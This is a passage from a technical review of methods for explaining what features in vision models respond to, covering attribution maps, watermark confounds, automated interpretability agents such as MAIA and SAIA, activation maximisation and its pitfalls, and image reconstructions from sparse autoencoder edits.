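Han and colleagues apply such a method, which they call CaFE, to SAE features. They start with a feature's activation on one patch and work backwards through the SAE and the vision transformer, dividing the activation among the inputs at each step. Their preferred rule for dividing it, AttnLRP, accounts for how attention moves information between patches. This produces a map of the image patches that contributed to the activation. For the feature that needs spilled pills and a frowning face, the most active patch was on the floor in the background, but the map highlighted the pills. Another feature looked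 like an open mouth, but its map suggested that it needed the eyes and nose as well.

They checked the maps with an insertion test. It starts from a blank image and adds patches from the photograph in order of importance, while recording how quickly the feature's activation recovers:

$$x_0 = \text{blank}, \qquad x_k = x_{k-1} + \text{the } k\text{-th most important patch}$$

The score is the area under the curve of activation against $k$, so an order that puts the responsible patches first scores higher. Ordering by attribution scored higher than ordering by activation in every reported layer, and somewhat higher even for features whose active patches were in the right place. The half-finished images look nothing like photographs, but the comparison is fair because both orders produce them.

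In layer 22 of a CLIP model, about 14% of the inspected features were active on patches that did not cause the activation. Few features before layer 9 had this mismatch, and all of those were active on the class token. With 100 features inspected per layer, the margin of error for the 14% is about seven points, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. Even at the low end of that range, several grids in every hundred would have heatmaps on the wrong part of the picture.

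An attribution map can show that a patch contributed without showing which property of the patch was responsible. A patch of a shop sign, for example, contains letters, paint and the edge of a board. Framing is even harder to attribute, because no patch contains the camera distance. Bender and colleagues used edits decoded from internal activity to find that a feature automatically named "tracks" responded to a central view down a receding track. An attribution map would probably have highlighted the rails whether the feature responded to them or to the view.

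### Do attribution maps reveal watermarks?

The classifier that used a source tag to recognise horses is the usual example of an attribution map exposing a shortcut. The map highlighted the tag, and researchers concluded that the map had shown what the classifier relied on. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether that conclusion follows from the highlighting.

One study trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it didn't help distinguish them. A third version had no watermarks. For each version, the study trained networks on five random divisions of the data with five random starting points.

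The networks trained on the unequal version relied on the watermark. Accuracy was measured as the chance of scoring a random dog picture above a random cat picture. For these networks, it was 92% when the test images had the same unequal mixture and 79% when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version had 89% accuracy on both test sets.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on test images with and without the watermark. If $A_p$ is the score for pixel $p$ and $W$ is the region that the watermark covers, the relative importance of the region is

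$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{p \in W} |A_p|}{\operatorname{mean}_{p} |A_p|}$$

A value of 1 means the region received as much importance as the average pixel. The value was about 2 for all three kinds of network whenever the watermark was present, and about 1 whenever it was absent. If the maps showed what a network relies on, the value should have been high for the networks that used the watermark and close to 1 for the others. It was actually highest for the networks trained without any watermarks. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on the unequal or the balanced version explained 2% to 3%.

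The researchers attribute this to the watermark being bright and sharp-edged. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps. They also repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures carried the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods gave the watermarked region less importance when the watermark was there.

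An attribution map of one picture therefore cannot show whether lettering or a watermark is a confound, because such marks stand out and the map will often highlight them either way. Changing which pictures had the watermark did reveal the networks that relied on it, through the fall from 92% to 79%.

This evidence comes from classifiers, and the study did not test single features, vision transformers or AttnLRP. It also used only the absolute values of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a map that separates positive from negative contributions would do better. CaFE has some independent support from its insertion test, which is itself a series of edits. But a test that averages over many features and images can succeed even if the map for one bicycle picture overstates the importance of the sign. A researcher can use the map to choose the sign as something to edit, then use the edit to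 test whether the feature responds to it.

### Agents that design and run the edits

Language models can also carry out the whole procedure. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, which used the vision-language model GPT-4V to write and run small programs. The programs could find the 15 ImageNet images that activated a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation on each. MAIA compared bow ties on pets and on children in one experiment, and added antelope horns to a horse in another.

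To limit confirmation bias, MAIA could ask a copy of GPT-4V that had no record of the experiments to describe the images. The researchers found that people still had to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on too few images.

"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tests an agent, MAIA, by having it describe 100 units from each of three networks. The paper compares MAIA's descriptions with those of an earlier program that only described example images and, for a quarter of the units, with those of human experts who used the same tools as MAIA. To score the descriptions, the paper uses generated pictures that should activate each unit and others that should not. MAIA did better than the earlier program on all three networks, and often about as well as the experts.

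Like the two-choice task, this scoring method can reward a description that includes a confound. If a feature responds to all bicycles and an agent describes it as "bicycles on plain backgrounds", pictures made to fit that description would activate the feature strongly, while unrelated pictures, such as one of a red bus, would not.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) corrected this with a successor called SAIA. SAIA looks for properties that affect how strongly a model detects a given object. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates pictures of the object with and without the property. If the model's scores for the two sets do not differ enough, SAIA revises the conclusion and runs more experiments, for up to ten rounds. Pictures of bicycles in busy streets would therefore expose the mistake about plain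 backgrounds. To use this method on an unnamed feature, a researcher would also need pictures of plain backgrounds without bicycles, since the bicycle itself could be the confound.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial detectors, each built to give a lower score when a chosen property was missing. The properties included colour, material, setting and a person's apparent age or gender. A language model compared the agents' descriptions with the true ones. For the detectors with the strongest dependence, it chose SAIA's description over those of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference. One of the alternatives was a version of MAIA with the same tools.

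Ten other detectors depended on two properties. Five required both, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and the other five required only one.

| The detector needs | SAIA found both properties | MAIA found both properties |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 |
| Either one | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the second group because it stopped after finding one property. In these detectors, as in the feature that responds to either a bicycle or lettering, one property has almost no effect when the other is present. An agent that had to test all four versions of each picture would be less likely to miss the second property. SAIA concluded that one of the bench detectors preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. Park benches are often wooden, so the agent had picked up a confound from its own images.

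Image generators can add confounds. When SAIA prompted for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. With few images of women for comparison, it was harder to discover that one detector required a man. SAIA still discovered this, even when the researchers deliberately made the generator more biased, but it needed more rounds. When the generator failed to follow instructions, SAIA often edited a real photograph instead. SAIA was less successful with detectors that had unusual biases, such as one that responded more strongly to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors may have limited the explanations it tried.

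They also ran SAIA on models in ordinary use. It reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, gives higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. Someone looking at a grid of example images could easily dismiss the repeated viewpoint in the cyclist images as a habit of photographers. Both results concern a model's final scores, so they do not show which features inside the model depend on the classroom or the viewpoint.

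Agents of this kind now label SAE features as well. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a version of MAIA up to 25 rounds to describe each feature, with instructions that recommend testing one to three new images or edits at a time. With three photographs and the same noise as in the bicycle and sign example, the margin of error for the lettering effect would be more than 1, so the agent could not distinguish an effect of 0.5 from zero. It could collect more photographs in later rounds, but only if it kept testing the same hypothesis.

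## Synthetic images and changes made inside the model

Editing an image tests a property that someone has already thought of, such as the presence of a shop sign or a plain wall. Two other methods don't require anyone to guess the property in advance. One generates an image from scratch to activate the feature, so it doesn't rely on existing photographs. The other changes the feature's activation inside the network and records the effects.

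### Building an image from noise

*Activation maximisation* looks for the image that activates a feature most. If $a(x)$ is the feature's activation for image $x$, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

Nobody can try every possible image, so the usual method starts with random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

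$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes.

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimizing an image from random noise "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For example, if a feature responds to all bicycles and 70% of the bicycles in the pool have plain backgrounds, the grid will show plain backgrounds even if they have no effect on the activation. Random noise contains neither bicycles nor plain backgrounds, and no optimization step will push the image towards a plain background if that does not raise the activation. Whatever appears in the finished image should therefore be there because it raised the activation.

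The plain formula rarely produces anything recognisable. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the "bell pepper" output of an ImageNet classifier, they got fine-grained noise, which the classifier still labelled a bell pepper. The noise did cause the activation, but photographs of peppers do not contain such noise, so the image reveals little about why those photographs activate the same output.

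### Assumptions that come with the constraints

To get recognisable images, researchers subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for looking unnatural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

They may also blur or shift the image between steps, or restrict where the search can go. All these constraints favour some images for reasons unrelated to the feature, and some can produce the very presentation properties that a reader wants to test:

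| Constraint | Possible effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image | Weakens edges and fine detail, including small lettering |
| Shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step | Weakens patterns that depend on an exact position or size |
| Concentrate the changes near the centre | Puts the subject in the middle |
| Start from an average of real photographs | Carries over their usual layout and background |
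| Search only among the outputs of an image generator | Adds what usually surrounds the subject in the generator's training images |

If the method itself concentrates changes near the centre, a centred bicycle in the result is no evidence that the feature responds to centring.

Image generators give the most realistic results. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers, $h$, into a picture, and a search for the $h$ whose picture $G(h)$ activates the feature most. They also show that many of these methods amount to sampling images in proportion to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the image under some model of natural pictures, and $p(y \mid x)$ is high when the image activates the chosen feature more than others in its layer. A generator therefore biases synthetic images as an image pool biases a grid. If it learned from pictures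 in which most bicycles stood against plain walls, the images for a bicycle feature will tend to show walls too.

*Feature Visualization* acknowledges this trade-off and places the methods on a spectrum from no constraints to dataset examples. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic and more connected to real use, but may introduce misleading correlations that weak constraints avoid. The claim about causes is therefore most secure for weakly constrained images, which are also the hardest to interpret.

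Still, a generator does not completely determine the synthetic images. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet pictures with the colour channels swapped. The synthetic images made for this classifier had swapped colours too, although the generator had learned to imitate normally coloured pictures. They also searched for images that would make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed branches with no birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the model's caption still mentioned a bird. The synthetic images suggested that the mention of a bird depended on the branch, a dependence that ordinary photographs would have hidden, and the edit supported this. The example concerns a whole model, however, and the researchers note that the error may come from its language component.

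### One maximum can mislead

A synthetic image can also contain inessential details that no constraint explains. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one channel had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together, with an added term that favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

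The article warns that pushing the images to differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. A detail that appears in only some of the images is probably not necessary for a high activation, and it may not contribute to the activation at all.

Experiments with people give the causal claim little support. If optimised images isolated causes, people who studied them should be better at predicting which part of a photograph matters. But they scored about the same as people who had studied dataset photographs in the occlusion test by Zimmermann and colleagues, and worse in the two-choice test by Borowski and colleagues. The synthetic images may still contain causal information that people could not learn from them, but that would limit their value as explanations.

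### Do networks process synthetic images like photographs?

Even if a property strongly activates a feature in a synthetic image, something else may activate it in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which this was certain to happen. They took a unit that responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and one that responds to doughnuts, with activation $D$. They also trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. From these they made a new unit:

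$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k)$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of the two original units. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second equals $F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the first term equals $D$ and the second is zero, so activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 in this way, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

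A second method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added a response that starts only above the highest activation they had observed for photographs. The synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer of another network then became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Ordinary networks do not contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for unaltered ones. They made a synthetic image for each class in Inception V1 and compared the activity it caused at every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would average 1 and two photographs of different classes would average 0. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, about what a photograph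 of a pizza would score against photographs of cats, and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural ones. This conclusion is broad for a study of one network, one way of making the images, and units in only the last layer. Even a perfect method might score below 1, because photographs of cats also have sofas and other surroundings in common, and an image showing only what causes the unit to respond would leave these out. But the missing surroundings seem unlikely to explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, where the network should already respond to parts of the animal.

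Their last argument is mathematical. Suppose a researcher knows only which images activate a feature most and least, and the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Guessing the midpoint for every other image gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller largest error for neural networks in general. For any feature, another feature has the same two extreme images and activations, and the rule's largest error on that second feature is at least this big.

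To illustrate the proof with the bicycle feature, let $x$ measure how plain the background behind one bicycle is, from 0 for a busy street to 1 for a bare wall. One feature stays at its minimum until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to its maximum at $x = 1$. Another rises from its minimum at $x = 0$ to its maximum at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both are lowest for the street and highest for the bare wall, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. No method that shows only the two extremes can distinguish them.

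This worst case shows why a better optimiser would not solve the problem, although it is not evidence that trained features often differ so much. A researcher needs to know how the activation changes between the extremes, and can find out by using edits and images from lower in the ranking.

### Objections that also apply to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues consider whether dataset images have the same weaknesses. The mathematical objection also applies to these images, because two features can have the same top ten images and still respond very differently to images close to those ten.

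Nanfack and colleagues showed that photographs can also be used to deceive deliberately. In the second fooling method, the added response could start at the 95th percentile of natural activations instead of above the maximum. The top photographs would then show something the unit does not usually respond to.

Dataset images pass the comparison of activity across layers because they are already natural images. Passing does not show that they are free of confounds, since a photograph of a bicycle against a wall is a natural image whether or not the wall affects the feature.

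Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring a network, not for confirming an explanation, and advise using them alongside dataset examples. Comparing the two is most useful when they differ. If the dataset examples show a wall and the synthetic images do not, the wall is a good candidate for an edit. If both show a wall, it may appear in the synthetic images because of the constraints used to generate them.

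### Matching the statistics of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced activation maximisation with a different goal. They choose a set of real reference images and adjust the synthetic image until it produces a similar distribution of activations in the network's earlier layers. For each channel, they sort the activations at all $P$ positions from largest to smallest. They do the same for every reference image, average the sorted lists, and reduce the difference:

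$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\big(z_{(j)} - \bar z^{\,\text{ref}}_{(j)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest activation for the synthetic image, and $\bar z^{\,\text{ref}}_{(j)}$ is the average $j$-th largest activation across the reference images. This discourages the repeated patterns that fill many optimised images, because a channel that is active at only a few positions in real images should also be active at only a few in the synthetic one.

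The resulting images are much easier to recognise. A separate CLIP model identified the intended class for 66.6% of the synthetic images made from one network, compared with 12.9% for an earlier method and 69.1% for real photographs.

For a neuron in the middle of a network, the reference images are the patches of training images with the highest mean activation, with at most one patch from each image. Because these are top-ranked examples, any confound they share could carry over to the synthetic image. The formula sorts the activations, which discards their positions, so a bias towards centred subjects should mostly disappear. But a plain wall, a line of lettering or a bicycle that fills the frame changes how many positions have high activations in some channels, so the synthetic image would move towards these properties too.

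Görgün and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that grass appears in many pictures of birds, so matching the references could add grass to the image for a neuron that responds only to beaks. To prevent this, they multiply each activation by a relevance score, obtained by tracing the neuron's activation backwards through the network. In their example of a neuron that responds to ears, one earlier channel was highly active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activity on the ears was relevant.

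That should remove many confounds if the relevance scores are accurate. But the attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested gave watermarks extra importance even in networks that did not rely on them. If the tracing method has the same weakness, a watermark shared by the references could remain after the weighting.

In one task of a user study with 58 participants, people rated how closely a synthetic image resembled the crops that activated the neuron most. They rated VITAL's images higher than the earlier method's, but copying an irrelevant background from the crops could also have raised the ratings. The study therefore cannot settle whether VITAL's images better show what the neuron responds to.

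One published example has the same ambiguity. The neurons most relevant to the "pineapple" class appeared to detect groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, because many of the training pictures show pineapples this way. They may be right, but the reference patches came from training images, so the other fruit could be a confound that the relevance scores failed to remove. Testing the neurons on photographs of single pineapples and of groups of other fruit would help distinguish the two explanations.

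### Changing a feature inside the network

Edited and synthetic images help to show what activates a feature. Researchers can also change the activation directly to see what the feature causes. If $h$ is the vector for one image patch, $z_k$ the activation of SAE feature $k$ on it, and $w_k$ the feature's direction, the changed vector is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 suppresses the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researcher compares the new prediction with the original one. Researchers can make the same change in a classifier or in a model that labels each region of the picture.

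What a feature causes can differ from what activates it. An SAE even uses separate weights for the two, because its encoder determines when the feature is active and its decoder determines the direction $w_k$. Suppose the model calculates its score for a class as a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, with weights $u$. The change in the score is then

$$\Delta s = (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,(u \cdot w_k)$$

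The image affects this result only through $z_k$. If $z_k$ is 4 and $u \cdot w_k$ is 0.5, suppressing the feature lowers the "bicycle" score by 2, whether the bicycle, the wall behind it or the two together produced the activation. The drop shows that the model uses the feature to recognise bicycles, but not whether the wall is a confound.

Naming a feature after its effect can therefore be as misleading as naming it after its top images. In the classifier that used a source tag to recognise horses, strengthening a feature for the tag could raise the "horse" score, although the feature does not respond to horses. The blank-image method of Ferrando and colleagues has a similar limit. It shows what a language model outputs when the feature is active, which may differ from what activates the feature.

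Joseph and colleagues compared photographs with and without added lettering and linked certain features to the text. By suppressing those features, they showed that the features affected the model's answers.

### Decoding the change as a picture

A change in a class score is only a number, so some researchers turn the altered activity back into a picture. One option is to steer an image generator, but *From Activation to Intervention* argues that this often requires separate training for each kind of representation. It also argues that because diffusion models produce an image gradually, it is less certain that the picture reflects the feature. The paper instead introduces RecSAEI, which uses a decoder trained to rebuild pictures from a vision transformer's patch vectors.

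RecSAEI is meant for features that are active on nearly the same images and regions, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. For a feature measured on patches, it works as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network and take the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. The SAE rewrites each of the 256 vectors using a few of its 16,384 features.
2. Find the smallest set of patches that together account for at least 80% of the feature's activation, and use no fewer than four.
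3. Multiply the feature's activation on these patches by $\gamma$, and use the formula above to add the resulting change to the original vectors.
4. Run the changed vectors through the last layer and decode them into a picture.
5. Compare the pictures with the feature reduced and increased.

The third step avoids a problem with the SAE's approximation. If the researchers replaced $h$ with the SAE's version of it, every error in that version would also affect the picture. They take the difference between two SAE reconstructions, so the errors cancel:

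$$D(z') - D(z) = W(z' - z) = (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

Here $D$ is the SAE's decoder and $W$ its matrix of directions.

In one example, the top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose, its prominence or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter, which supported the pale-feather explanation.

Features in DINOv3's class token, which summarises the whole image, need an extra step because the picture decoder takes only patch vectors. The researchers trace each class-token feature back to the patch features that influence it, then change a combination of those patch features. In the three cases they show in most detail, the most influential patch feature was strongest on the background. Earlier researchers called it an "elsewhere" feature because it helps to indicate that an object is somewhere else in the image.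 Someone who saw only its heatmaps could easily mistake it for a background feature.

### Testing the reconstructions on matched pairs

To test whether these pictures improve an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, predict which of two new photographs activated a feature more. They used 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, with five pairs per feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

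The two photographs in a pair had to be more similar, by the network's own measure, than 99% of random pairs. The less active one also had to have an activation below 15% of the other's. Such pairs are harder than the two-choice tests that compare unrelated photographs, because two similar pictures will often share a background and a camera distance. For DINOv3, the accuracies were:

| Evidence shown to the judge | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
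|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on the top images | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activation photographs helped much more than reconstructions did. On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, adding low-activation photographs to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while adding reconstructions raised it by 1.9. The researchers also tested a second network, SigLIP 2. Across all eight combinations, adding low-activation photographs to the top images raised accuracy by about five points on average, and adding reconstructions as well raised it by about one more.

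That extra point is probably real, since accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations, but small for such an elaborate procedure. For a researcher with limited time, the low-activation images are a better place to start because they need no decoder.

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding reconstructions to the top images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, which is probably too large a drop to be noise. The paper notes that ImageNet's broader categories make the test easier, which could explain a small gain but not a loss. Poorer features may be part of the reason. The DINOv3 SAE had nearly twice the reconstruction error on ImageNet as on NABirds, with the same amount of training even though ImageNet is more varied. But SigLIP 2 gained half a point on ImageNet, so this explanation is uncertain.

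The test also provides little evidence about features that respond to backgrounds. Before choosing the 1,000 features, the researchers removed those with more than 20% of their activation outside the box around the bird, car or other object. This suits a study of fine differences between birds, but it removes many of the features whose example images are easiest to misread. A test for background confounds would need to keep those features and use pairs of images that show the same object in different surroundings.

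### Errors from the decoder and the judge

RecSAEI's picture decoder was trained on the vectors of real photographs, but the third step gives it vectors that may not correspond to any photograph. The decoder will still produce a picture, and may fill in details that usually accompanied similar vectors during training. If strengthening a bicycle feature turned a brick wall white, the white could come from the feature's direction, the network's last layer or the decoder. Applying a change of the same size in other directions would show whether the wall turns white anyway.

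The researchers ran the decoded pictures back through the network to check whether the feature had changed as intended. It moved in the right direction in 64.4% of cases for patch features and 87.0% for class-token features. In some of the failures, the feature may not have changed at all, because the SAE sets most activations to zero. Even so, those pictures did not have the intended effect on the feature, and discarding them before showing the rest to a judge would be a sensible precaution.

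A large change inside the network may be lost when the result is decoded into an image. In one comparison, the researchers changed the patches directly along the gradient of a class-token feature instead of using SAE directions, which raised the feature's activation by 342.5 inside the network. When they decoded the result and ran the picture through the network again, the activation was 18.5 lower than for the unedited reconstruction. The picture had degraded into severe colour shifts and other artefacts.

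The judge is another source of error. In two smaller tests, each with 200 NABirds features, its accuracy with the top images alone was 63.4% and 70.6%, compared with 66.3% in the main test. Different samples of features could explain some of the variation. In the test with the higher score, marking the active patches with outlines instead of a heatmap lowered accuracy to 67.0%. This change affected accuracy more than adding the reconstructions did.

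GPT-5.6-Terra may also choose the photograph that looks more like the examples without identifying the property they share. To test this, the researchers had it write a one-sentence description of the examples and then judge from that sentence alone. Accuracy was 67.3% with descriptions based on the top and low-activation images, and 67.1% when reconstructions were added. When the model saw the images directly, adding reconstructions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The researchers suggest that one sentence cannot hold all the information in the images. But if reconstructions helped mainly by revealing that a feature responds to, for example, white tails, one sentence should be enough to say so.

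Human judges would help, but they could also choose by resemblance. A more direct test is to edit real photographs. For the tail feature, a researcher could whiten the tails of both perched and flying birds, recolour equally large areas of other feathers as a control, and measure the feature's activation on each version.
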